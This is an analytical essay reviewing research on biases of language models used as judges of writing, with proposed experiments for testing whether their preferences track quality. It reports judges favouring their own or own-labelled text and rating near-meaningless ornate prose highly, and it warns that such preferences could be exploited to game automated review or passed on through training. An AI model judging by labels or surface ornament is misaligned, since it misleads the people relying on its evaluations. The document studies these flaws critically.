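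In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two strong models score the answers of 20 others to 100 questions, and kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own.

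Language models evidently do not all favour their own text. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

The researchers say that the baseline also removes general preferences for length or style, but as defined it can't, because it includes every neutral pair twice, with each answer in turn as the target. When a judge prefers the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two entries counts. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whichever answers it prefers. A judge that likes short answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers. The two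 scoring models' scores also differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the individual answers, so some of the "equal" pairs may have differed in quality.

### Do judges recognise their own text?

Strictly defined, self-preference means that a judge chooses a text because it recognises the text as its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with news article summaries written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and people. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

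The researchers inferred self-preference without human ratings, from the fact that when two models judged each other's summaries, the rates at which each chose its own added up to more than 100%. Noise can produce such a total even if neither model favours itself. Suppose model A writes better summaries and chooses its own 80% of the time. If model B judges by the same standard but less reliably, it might choose A's summaries 60% of the time and its own 40%. The two rates then add up to 120%. The models did differ greatly in reliability. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

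To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were over 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship. The judges did not systematically favour the retrained models' summaries, so the training had probably not improved the summaries.

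However, the training also made models more confident in comparisons generally. A model that gives more extreme answers to both questions could seem to recognise and favour its own summaries more strongly, even if recognition did not cause the preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of summaries, using GPT-5's verdicts as the standard of quality, the self-preference of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became negative. They were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

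### Is predictable text better text?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, because a model usually assigns high probability to the words in its own writing. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text with this property, called low perplexity. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern among related models. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models gave 9,312 verdicts comparing answers from all four families, and no judge saw its own answers.

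To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers kept the answers fixed and compared the judges, as the next table shows. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for others, mixes the two. It made Qwen look strongly biased only because Qwen wrote the strongest answers.

| Author's family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
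|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but noise in the judges' verdicts could explain some of them. Yi's answers were the weakest, and a Yi judge that used the same criterion as the other judges but was noisier would support them at a rate closer to 50%. Noise is a poor explanation for Gemma's difference, because the other judges mostly rejected its answers while Gemma's judge mostly chose them. Gemma's judge also changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, which should have brought its support for Gemma's answers closer to 50%.

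The family preference did not shrink when the researchers took human verdicts on quality into account. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and the researchers could use 248 of these in the analysis. On a log-odds scale, where zero means no preference, the estimate for those 248 pairs was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. The annotators often disagreed, so smaller differences in quality could still play a part.

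Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to the judge than answers from other families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for its own family and −1.38 for the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adding predictability to the analysis reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still statistically significant.

This doesn't show that familiarity caused 61% of the preference, as Awuni and colleagues note. Related models may choose the same facts, organise them in the same way and make the same mistakes, all of which also make an answer more predictable. A causal test would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing anything else.

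*Beyond the Surface* comes closer to such a test. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same attractive style, with little change in meaning. The DBG score then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Style therefore seems to explain much of the effect in these cases. But the rewriting could also have removed differences in clarity, which would be differences in quality.

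Familiarity can also be evidence of quality. In the neuroscience test, the real abstract usually had the lower perplexity. Its results were more predictable to the models because they fitted what the models had learned. A preference based on low perplexity can therefore be accurate when familiar statements tend to be true, but it can mislead when only the phrasing is familiar.

### Taking the prose away

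*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in prose by giving ten recent models the same 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, style, character or setting. Each model repeatedly picked 20 as the most useful for a single story. The same ten models then rated the selections on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each selection.

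The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some judges also rated their own selections higher, by 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. But most other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too. After adjusting for the average quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.18 points.

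Nearly all of that came from two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same scores. Without them, self-preference was 0.003 points. Excluding judges after seeing their scores can be risky, but another analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary among them also found no significant effect.

The result suggests that a model's distinctive choice of material doesn't lead it to favour its own work. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the adjustment relies on the judges' own average ratings. Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the familiarity account, since each model's own selection should be the most familiar to it. That inference is weak because all the sentences came from the same pool and appeared in random order, so the wording had none of the predictability of a model's own prose.

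### Changing the author's name

Laurito and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment in Sweden, in which researchers sent employers the same job application letters under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Any difference in the responses had to come from the name. Replacing human prose with model prose changes much more than the apparent author. An LLM choosing between someone's own résumé and a model's rewrite might prefer the rewrite because it describes the person's experience more clearly. To isolate the effect of authorship, a test has to keep the text the same, as the Swedish experiment did.

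In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges a selection labeled as either the judge's own or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, and six both raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's.

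The effect also appeared with 90 research proposals, after another model had made their styles more alike. The "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the rating for novelty by 0.24. It lowered the rating for feasibility by 0.12, so the label didn't simply make judges rate everything higher.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested a subtler label by changing only the filenames of four texts he had written, none of them available online. Some filenames included a person's name, and others included "ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Gemini". Three current models gave the writing 10,944 ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

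The models did not consistently favour their own family's name. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol rated text 0.04 points lower under its own family's name than under rivals' names, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated it 0.10 points lower, and Gemini 4 Argon rated it 0.05 points higher. These averages include larger effects in both directions. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated a book extract 0.56 points lower under the name "Claude" than under its rivals' names, but an exam answer 0.75 points higher.

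Four texts are too few to show which kinds of writing produce which effect. In a small follow-up on the exam answer, uploading the file changed both the ratings and the effect of the label. A company's name in a filename is a weaker cue than a statement that the text is the judge's own, which may explain why Chae and colleagues found a larger and more consistent effect.

### How much goes to quality, familiarity and labels?

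The designs assign different amounts to each explanation, and several hold one or more of them constant.

| Study | Quality | Familiarity or style | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | Not separated; people's choices serve as the limit | Not separated from quality | None shown |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | 95–97% of self-favouring choices correct for the two strongest models in mathematics | Not measured | None shown |
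| *Beyond the Surface* | Three other models' verdicts subtracted | Same style for both answers cuts one score from 18.7 to 7.2 | None shown |
| Roytburg and colleagues | 89.6% of apparent bias matched by the control for judging errors | Part of the remaining 10.4% at most | None shown |
| Awuni and colleagues | Human verdicts leave the estimate almost unchanged | Estimate falls by 61% with predictability included | None shown |
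| Chae and colleagues | Average ratings and strictness explain nearly all of the blind gap | Differences in prose removed | 0.43 points out of 7 |
| Popov | Held constant | Held constant | Between −0.10 and +0.05 points out of 10 for own family |

The percentages measure different things and can't be added up. The 95–97% is a share of choices, the 89.6% a share of apparent bias, and the 61% a change in a statistical estimate.

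Most of these studies also compare one model's work with another's, so their controls remove any preference the models share, including one for the way models write. A judge could have no particular preference for its own text and still choose almost any model's text over a person's, so Roytburg and colleagues' result doesn't mean that 89.6% of the preference for model-written over human text is noise.

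The product descriptions remain the clearest case of that broader preference. The models chose the model-written description 89% of the time, too far above 50% to be guessing, and they saw no labels. They responded to something in the text that did not persuade the research assistants, perhaps familiar wording or a clearer arrangement of the features. Laurito and colleagues did not measure how predictable the models found each description, and they had no independent standard for which one was better.

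## When models and readers disagree about writing, does the model see more or is it fooled?

Experimenters can check a sum or count the clicks on a headline, but they have no comparable way to check which of two short stories is better. When an LLM judge and human readers disagree about a story, the judge may have found a merit that the readers missed, or something in the prose may have fooled it. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by testing the judge on texts made worse in a known way, or by checking whether its scores are consistent with one another.

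### Rating nonsense

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 story in The Star from the news agency AFP, describes experiments by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words about the body, film noir or technology, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. The most extreme versions were almost meaningless, including one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

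Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. They consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. The work had not yet been peer reviewed. AFP gives no scores or numbers of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A high score for one strange sentence doesn't prove that the model was fooled. The original text is three flat statements, and a reader might find the strange version more interesting as literature. Some admired poems are also hard to paraphrase. A fairer comparison would use the same ornate words twice, once in sentences that make sense and once in sentences that don't. If a judge rated both equally, its ratings would reflect the vocabulary and not whether the sentences made sense.

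Heilig's tests with arguments are easier to interpret. The models' ratings of an argument sometimes fell when he added nonsense to it, which is defensible because a meaningless passage makes the writing worse. But the ratings also sometimes rose, and that is much harder to defend because nonsense gives no reason to believe a conclusion.

Heilig had published details of a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had changed the chatbot to recognise them. The newer models may also have learned the phrases from his published account. A low score for those phrases now wouldn't show that a model had become better at noticing nonsense, so testing that would require new phrases.

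### Are people any harder to fool?

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP he wasn't sure people are very different from models. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots and biases.

People's literary judgments depend on more than the text. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 models evaluate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one anecdote in many styles, and versions by GPT-4. Labels naming the author could reverse how people judged the same literary features, and they affected the models even more.

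That result supports Shevlin's general point, but a label is information from outside the text, whereas Heilig's models misjudged the words themselves. AFP reports no human ratings of Heilig's sentences, so we can't tell from his experiment whether people would be fooled too. If they were, the models would still be wrong, and human ratings would be a poor way to detect the error.

Shevlin also warned that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of journals that use LLMs to review submissions. An author who knew which phrases raised the reviewing model's scores could add them without improving the paper. Heilig is also concerned about training, because companies use models to judge other models' work, so one version could pass its preference for such phrases on to the next.

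### Which kinds of damage lower the score?

Heilig's results suggest that fancy words matter a great deal. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, found almost the opposite by damaging literary texts in different ways. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered a model's scores by only 0.41 points, with a spread of ±0.46 across repetitions. Damage to the structure lowered them by 2.8 points, and loss of the author's voice lowered them by 2.3.

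Both findings can be true. Moëll removed difficult words from texts that had a structure and a voice, whereas Heilig added striking words to a text that had very little of either. A judge could reward ornament when there is little else to assess and mostly ignore it otherwise. They also tested different texts, and perhaps different models.

Moëll's result shows that a model judge can respond to something that matters in a story, when the damage is large. Most readers would agree that a story gets worse when its structure breaks down, so the result is not evidence that models detect more than people do.

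Moëll also found that the reasons a model gives for its scores don't always match what changes the scores. A judge that praises a story's "layered symbolism" may have responded to something else. Its explanation is useful only if it includes a specific claim that somebody can check, like the one Sancho's kinsmen made when they tasted leather and iron in the wine.

### Disagreeing with trained annotators

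*Beyond Correctness* uses a test called WritingPreferenceBench to compare model judges' preferences in creative writing with people's. Twenty models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction. After the researchers removed responses with serious errors, annotators with eight hours of training rated the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The test includes only pairs of responses for which at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

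The general-purpose judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, which the researchers describe as indistinguishable from chance, but the 14 judges varied widely. The best agreed with the annotators on over two thirds of the English pairs, while OpenAI's o3 agreed on only 42.0% of the Chinese ones. Someone guessing on 600 pairs would nearly always score between 46% and 54%, so o3 was probably responding to something in the Chinese texts that the annotators disliked or ignored. Its score could also be explained by a habit of choosing the text in one position, if the annotators' favourite appeared more often in the other.

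The judges' accuracy also varied between genres. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poems and 34.8% of English scripts. For o3, the figures were 72.0% and 21.7%. The researchers conclude that judges rely on superficial features of each genre and have no general sense of good writing.

Some of this variation is noise, because certain genres have very few pairs. The percentages imply about 25 pairs of English poems, 23 of English scripts and 11 of Chinese poems. With 23 pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The 45-point gap for Gemini-2.5-Pro has a margin of about 25 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it, although the researchers picked it out as an extreme case.

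On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and the average agreement was 32%. Three judges matched the annotators on only 4 of the 23 pairs. Random guessing would produce a score that low or lower about once in 770 attempts. The judges all saw the same 23 pairs, so their scores are not 14 independent results. Still, they seem to share a preference about scripts that the annotators didn't have. We can't tell from the scores whether the judges understand something about scripts that the annotators missed or have all learned the same bad habit.

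### Were the annotators' choices arbitrary?

One small reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, matched the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and did better than chance in every English genre. No model could have matched them that well if they had chosen more or less at random, so they must have responded to something consistent in the texts that most of the judges either didn't detect or valued differently.

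That consistent feature may still not be quality. In English, the responses annotators preferred varied about three times as much in length as those they rejected, and included more very long texts. The researchers limited length differences within pairs, but length could still have helped a model predict some of the choices.

The researchers credit the reward model's success to the reasoning it writes before it decides, but the evidence for this is weak. The 81.8% is the best result of one model in one language, and the three models of this kind averaged 64.6% across both languages. One of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. The published results also seem to contain a copying error, because two different reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average.

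WritingPreferenceBench can't reveal quality that people don't perceive, because it leaves out every pair on which the annotators saw no clear difference. If a model judge detected a real merit that all the annotators missed, the benchmark would either exclude the pair or mark the judge wrong. It can still show that a judge misses differences that trained people see.

### Full marks for model stories

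In August 2026, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared 100 stories from Reddit with 100 stories by five recent models. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 on six of eleven dimensions, including originality, value and overall creativity. Readers rated the two groups almost equally.

The table shows how many points higher the model-written stories scored on average.

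| Dimension | Readers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |

On overall creativity, the judge and the readers favoured the model-written stories by nearly the same amount. Only the judge's difference is statistically significant, because the readers' scores varied more. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90, which left almost no room to rate the model-written ones higher. Readers favoured the model-written stories on all eleven dimensions except surprise, although most of those differences could be due to chance.

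The judge and the readers differed most on novelty. Random errors explain this less easily than they explain gaps between rates of choice, because they raise a rating about as often as they lower it and so leave the average difference unchanged. The judge therefore probably responded to something in the model-written stories that the readers didn't value as novelty.

Translation may be part of the reason. Over 91% of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, and each model had translated its own. Anyone who read the Italian versions was therefore comparing prose written by models, even when the original author was human. Translation might have removed differences in style that the judge could detect in English.

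### Does the judge see hidden originality?

If the judge had detected merits that readers missed, we might expect it to find more of them in some stories than in others. But it gave all 100 model-written stories the same mark for originality, even though they came from five models and followed many different prompts. Whatever made the judge favour the group, its scores don't show which of these stories are more original.

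The researchers also calculated how predictable each story's words were to the judge. Stories with more predictable words tended to score higher, and the link was strongest for originality and novelty. The judge's instructions defined originality as the statistical rarity of a story's approach, which predictable wording does not suggest, though a new idea can appear in ordinary language. Readers also slightly favoured more predictable stories, mainly on effectiveness and elaboration, so the pattern is not unique to the judge.

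The judge also seemed to rate creativity on a different basis from the readers. Its creativity scores correlated with its scores for elaboration but not with those for surprise. The readers' creativity scores correlated with their scores on all ten other dimensions, especially novelty and originality. The researchers infer that the judge's scores reflect the surface of a text, while the readers' scores reflect its deeper qualities.

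That inference doesn't account for a difference in method. The judge scored each dimension in a separate request, without access to its other scores, because the researchers had found that its scores were too similar to one another when it gave all eleven at once. Readers rated each story on all the dimensions together, so a good general impression could have raised all of their scores. Some of the connections among the readers' scores may therefore come from rating the dimensions together.

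### How well could any judge match these readers?

Even among the human-written stories, where a preference for machine writing can't affect the results, the judge ranked stories quite differently from the readers. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Each story received only 2.2 human ratings on average, so the readers' averages are themselves unreliable. If two readers' ratings of the same story had a correlation r, the average of n readers would have a reliability of

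nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, for example, and n is 2.2, the reliability is 0.49. Even scores that matched the average rating of all possible readers would then correlate at only √0.49, or 0.70, with these readers' ratings. For roughly normal scores, a τ of 0.23 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35, half that maximum. The judge's scores may therefore match readers' general view of creativity more closely than the 0.23 suggests. The same correction makes little difference for surprise, because a correlation near zero stays near zero.

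How closely a model's ratings match those of human readers also depends on the model. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two models' ratings of originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration with human ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched the human averages for both human and model-written texts. GPT-4o's matched them less well, with a negative correlation in one case, and it tended to score the model-written texts higher. So a model's ratings of literary creativity can match people's, at least on some material, and language models do not inevitably favor machine prose.

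But like WritingPreferenceBench, this test scores models by their agreement with human ratings, so it can't show that Claude perceives more than people do. It would have ranked GPT-4o second even if GPT-4o had been the more perceptive judge.

### Why agreement among models is not enough

A defender of LLM judges might point out that the judges often agree with one another much more than readers do. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94% agreement between model evaluations of literature, with the model reviewing its assessment over several rounds. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5-mini made all of the evaluations, so the figure measures one model's consistency with itself.

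Agreement implies accuracy only if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose two judges choose between pairs of stories and agree 94% of the time. By the formula used earlier for human readers, each would be right about 97% of the time if their errors were independent and they were better than chance. But two copies of a judge that always chose the longer story would always agree, and they would be right only when the longer story was better. Repeated runs of one model are much more like these copies than like independent readers.

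Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In the neuroscience test by Luo and colleagues, the same cases tended to be difficult for different models. The model judges that disagreed with the annotators on English scripts also came from several companies. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers train many of them in similar ways, so they can share errors as well as knowledge.

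The same caution applies to human agreement. The WritingPreferenceBench annotators, for example, practised together on 50 examples. Their agreement is better evidence of quality than agreement among models only if quality means how such readers respond to a text. Otherwise, agreement within either group shows only that the group responds consistently, and an outside check is needed to determine what it responds to.

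### The allegory that most judges missed

Some disagreements are about what a story contains. In the 2026 Unslop fiction contest, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reported AI allegories that most of the judges had missed, and other readers disputed them. An allegory is a story whose characters and events stand for something else. Readers who miss a real allegory may underrate the story, but a determined reader can find one in almost anything.

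Suppose a story is about a lighthouse keeper whose lamp the harbour authority plans to replace, and someone claims that the keeper stands for a language model awaiting retirement. The author's notes would be good evidence if they mentioned this intended symbolism before the story was finished. For a machine-written story, the prompt and any written planning could provide the same kind of evidence. Asking the model afterwards would be much less useful, because it could probably give a plausible explanation for a theme that played no part in the writing.

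The author's intention doesn't settle the matter, though. A writer can plan an allegory and fail to get it into the story, or write one without meaning to. Evidence from the text would be details that the allegorical reading explains and the literal story doesn't, for example if the keeper has to answer strangers' questions through a slot in the door and forgets every visitor by morning. The allegorical claim is weaker if the reader must ignore half the plot to make it work.

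It also matters how often the reader finds the same allegory in stories that lack it. Suppose 10 of 100 stories contain the allegory, and the reader finds it in 9 of those 10. If the reader also finds it in 60% of the other 90 stories, that makes 54 false discoveries, and only 14% of the reported allegories are real. If the reader finds it in just 5% of the other stories, 67% are real. We can't tell from a persuasive interpretation of a single story which kind of reader produced it.

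If several other readers independently described the keeper as a machine facing replacement, without being told what to look for, they would probably be responding to the text. Their agreement would count for much less if they had already read the proposed interpretation, because people can often see a theme once they know to look for it. An experimenter could measure this effect by suggesting an invented allegory to some readers instead and asking whether they saw it in the text.

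If the allegory is there, people can perceive it, since a person found it and can point to the details, though most readers may miss it without help. Its presence doesn't make the story good, because an allegory can be clumsy or leave the characters lifeless.

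## Which experiments could show that a model's preference tracks real quality?

To test whether an LLM judge tracks quality, an experimenter needs pairs of texts in which one is better by a standard that doesn't depend on the judge. The experimenter can get such pairs by damaging one copy of a text, by waiting for an event that reveals which text did better, or by measuring how each text affects its readers. To show that the judge detects differences in quality that people miss, the experimenter must also have readers choose between the same texts.

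### Planting a flaw in an argument

A judge could prefer one of two unrelated essays for many reasons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues describe a similar problem in testing what models know about grammar in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* A model may find "He went to the store herself" more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", even though only the second is grammatical, because "he" is a much more common subject than "Cordelia". They therefore defend the use of minimal pairs, which are two sentences with nearly the same message, only one of them grammatical. Experiments on quality can apply the same idea by planting a difference in quality between two otherwise similar texts.

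Suppose the clean text is this short argument. Ten schools moved their start time from eight o'clock to nine, and absence fell from 12% to 8%. In neighbouring schools that kept the old hours, absence stayed at 12%. The later start therefore reduced absence by four percentage points.

To damage the argument, the experimenter changes the neighbouring schools' second figure from 12% to 11%. Those schools improved by a point without a later start, so the evidence now supports a reduction of only three points, but the conclusion still claims four. A figure of 10%, 9% or 8% makes the flaw larger. At 8%, the evidence gives no reason to credit the later start at all. The experiment then has these steps:

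1. Write 200 arguments of this kind on different subjects, and have specialists confirm that each clean version is sound.
2. Make four damaged versions of each, with a conclusion that overstates the effect by one, two, three or four points. In half of the arguments, the damage should raise a figure instead of lowering it, so that a preference for larger numbers doesn't help.
3. Make one more version with a harmless change, such as twelve schools instead of ten.
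4. Ask the judge which of two versions is the better argument, in both orders, without mentioning any flaw.
5. Ask readers the same question, showing each reader only one pair from each argument.
6. Plot accuracy against the size of the flaw.

The table gives invented results that would support the claim. Both versions in the top row are sound, so the figures there show how often the judge and the readers chose the original over the version with the harmless change.

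| Overstatement in points | Judge | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 86% | 71% |
| 4 | 92% | 86% |

The evidence for hidden quality is in the second row, where the judge has a d′ of about 0.5 and the readers do no better than guessing. The readers' success with larger flaws shows that they understood the task and were trying. The judge's accuracy also rises with the size of the flaw, whereas a judge that only noticed whether two figures were equal would do equally well at every size above zero.

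Three results would count against the claim. If the judge stayed near 50% in every row, it would not be responding to the flaw. If it strongly favoured the original in the top row, it would be responding to something about the edit other than the flaw. If the readers' curve matched the judge's, the judge would be tracking quality but not detecting anything people miss.

### Planting a continuity error in a story

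*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) introduced a way to plant contradictions in stories. A model picks a moderately important fact from the first act and rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten later acts, so the ending contradicts the beginning. At least three people checked each result. They accepted about 70% of the planted errors, which left 207 flawed stories to mix with 207 originals.

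Nine undergraduate English majors judged whether 50 of these stories contained an error and were right 76% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored 76% on the full set. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, no model scored above 61%. These models are old by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges, but the kinds of error are still useful to know. People mostly overlooked details, while models more often reported errors that weren't there, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction.

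In this test, every flawed story contained machine-written changes and every sound story was an untouched original, so a model could score well by recognising machine editing. A fairer test would use the same materials but pair each version of the first act, original and rewritten, with each version of the later acts. Two of the four resulting stories would be consistent and two contradictory, and rewritten passages would appear equally often in both kinds. A judge that only liked or disliked rewritten passages would then be right half the time.

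A test that inserts contradictions into a text also needs controls with consistent insertions, because a judge may report errors that the insertion itself caused. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) inserted pairs of contradictory statements into long stories, along with 24 control pairs whose statements agreed. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported the targeted kind of contradiction in 25% of the controls and some kind of error in 79%, mostly a shift in style caused by the insertion.

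An experimenter can make a continuity error harder to find by placing the two contradictory statements further apart. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that, in machine-written stories, the average gap was 31.0% of the story for contradictions about geography and 4.7% for confusions of perspective. A longer gap may well hide an error from people, who have limited working memory, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's detection rate did not reliably vary with the gap or the length of the story. Long stories are therefore a promising place to look for flaws that a model detects and readers miss. Most readers would presumably see such a flaw if shown the two passages together, so finding one would support only a weaker version of the claim that models detect differences people cannot perceive.

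A planted error also has to make the story worse. Ahuja and colleagues mention Dr Watson's war wound, whose location changes between Sherlock Holmes stories, and few people would call those stories bad because of it. Both story tests asked models to find errors, but a model that can find an error when asked may still ignore it when choosing the better story. A test of its preferences therefore has to ask it to choose between stories.

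### Predicting outcomes that nobody knows yet

A judge can also compare texts before anyone can know which will succeed. Suppose 200 charities each plan to send two versions of a fundraising letter to random halves of a mailing list. Both versions make the same request, give the same facts and are the same length. Before the letters go out, the experimenter records which version of each letter is preferred by a model that has finished training and has no web access. A group of readers chooses between the same versions. The experimenter then deposits all the choices, the exact prompt and the planned analysis with an independent registry and waits for the donations.

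If experimenters register the model's predictions before the results exist, the model can't be remembering those results, and the experimenters can't try many prompts and report only the one that worked. If a judge with no ability answered 20 different prompts on 100 pairs, and its answers to different prompts were unrelated, the best prompt would be right about 59% of the time by luck. The studies in which models outperformed experts at judging research ideas included some ideas published after the model's training, but the researchers already had the results when they ran the tests.

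Small mailings give unreliable labels. If one letter would bring donations from 6% of recipients and the other from 5%, the better letter will come out ahead about 76% of the time with 500 recipients each, and about 99% of the time with 5,000. When the outcome identifies the better text with probability L and a judge identifies it with probability q, the judge will appear to be right with probability

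qL + (1 − q)(1 − L)

A judge that picks the better letter 70% of the time would therefore seem to be right about 60% of the time with the small mailings and 69% with the large ones. An experimenter who ignored the effect of mailing size could dismiss a capable judge.

The claim would gain support if the judge predicted the better letters well above chance and the readers did not. It would be weakened if the judge stayed near chance over many large mailings, or if a simple rule such as "choose the letter with shorter sentences" worked just as well. In the last case, the judge might still be useful for forecasting, but its success would be no reason to think it had detected anything more than sentence length.

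### Measuring what a text does to its readers

A text can help its readers in ways they don't notice. To test for this, an experimenter might start with 30 leaflets about medical devices, such as one on how to use an inhaler. Each leaflet has two versions with the same instructions, and people who compare them side by side can't say which is better. The experimenter records which version of each leaflet the model prefers. A new group of people then reads one version each, assigned at random, and tries to use the device the next day. Observers who don't know which version each person read count the mistakes.

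Each person sees only one version because reading both would teach the instructions twice. If people made fewer mistakes after reading the versions the judge preferred, the judge would have detected a real difference in quality that readers couldn't see. If mistakes were equally common with both versions, and the trial was large enough to rule out a useful difference, the judge's preference would not be tracking this kind of quality. The trial needs enough leaflets as well as enough people. A judge choosing at random would pick the better version for about 15 of the 30 leaflets, and luck would be an unlikely explanation only if it picked the better version for at least 20.

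*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Google that comes close to this design. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both. The 31 texts covered fields such as medicine, law and finance, and the researchers excluded people with a background in the field. They wrote two multiple-choice questions for each text without seeing the simplified versions.

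People who read the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals (a gain of 3.9 points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was 14.6 points for medical research articles. The overall gain persisted when people could not look back at the text. The trial shows that a model can produce text that people understand better, and that researchers can measure this without asking anyone which text is better written.

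The trial doesn't show that the improvement was hidden from readers. Those who read the simplified texts also found the task easier, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and were more confident in their answers, so people could probably have told the versions apart side by side. To test for hidden quality, researchers would have to repeat the trial with smaller changes that readers can't rank.

### Ruling out shortcuts

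In all of these designs, a judge could make the right choice for the wrong reason. Six controls rule out the most likely shortcuts.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Give both texts the same content and length | The judge prefers more information or more words |
| Paraphrase both texts into another style and ask again | The judge prefers a particular style |
| Hide who wrote each text, and have the same author write both | The judge responds to a name or recognises its own writing |
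| Repeat the test with judges from other model families | The preference is peculiar to one model or its relatives |
| Match the perplexity of the two texts | The judge prefers predictable wording |
| Include meaningless text in a prestigious style | The judge rewards impressive vocabulary |

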